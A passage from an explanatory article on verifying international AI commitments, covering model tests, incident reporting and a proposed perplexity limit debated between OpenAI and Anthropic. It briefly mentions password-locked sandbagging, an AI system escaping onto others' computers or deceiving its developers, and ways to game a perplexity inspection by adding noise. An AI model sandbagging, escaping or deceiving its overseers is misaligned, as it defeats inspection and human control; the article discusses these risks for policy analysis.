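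Tests of finished models avoid this difficulty because they measure what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. Anyone can run them on open-weight models, as the American government does with Chinese ones. To test an unreleased model, an inspector must rely on the company to provide the right version with its full abilities intact. A company could supply a weaker version, or train the model to do badly on dangerous tasks unless someone enters a password.

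Incident reports are the hardest to check. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government stayed silent for two days, until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. It could not have hidden the accident for long, and that September it signed a convention requiring governments to report such accidents quickly. AI incidents release nothing like radiation that other countries could detect. If an AI system escapes onto other people's computers, the victims may notice, but if it only deceives its own developers, they may be the only people who know. Protecting employees who report incidents might therefore bring more of them to light than a treaty clause would, though a Chinese employee who reported one to a foreigner would be taking an enormous risk.

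### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far their models could exceed human performance, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

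A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Its perplexity on a text is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. Suppose the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the words of a three-word text. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

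Testing how well a model predicts text has advantages as a way to verify commitments. An inspector could keep the test text secret, run the test in a few hours and get one number that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what is dangerous. Early training also consists mostly of prediction, and models that predict better have generally been more capable.

Kaplan replied four days later. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model far better at programming or hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text, which may even get worse. A company near the limit would have a reason to stop improving prediction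 and put all its effort into reinforcement learning. It could also add a little noise to the model's probabilities before an inspection.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so each had commercial reasons to prefer a measure that suited its own models. Kaplan's technical objection still looks right, and anyone with an open-weight model can test it by measuring perplexity before and after reinforcement learning. Publishing Anthropic's figures was also a small sacrifice, because competitors can learn from them. OpenAI gives up nothing under its proposal until other companies accept it.

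A measurement might still work despite Kaplan's objection. Seismic magnitude was once just as easy to misread, and it became a fair guide to a bomb's size only after both sides had measured the same explosions in different ways. American and Chinese testers could do something similar with an open-weight model, which neither government would have to declare or hand over. They could each run their own tests, compare the results and find out how closely perplexity, computing power and practical skill agree before anybody relied on them to enforce a limit.
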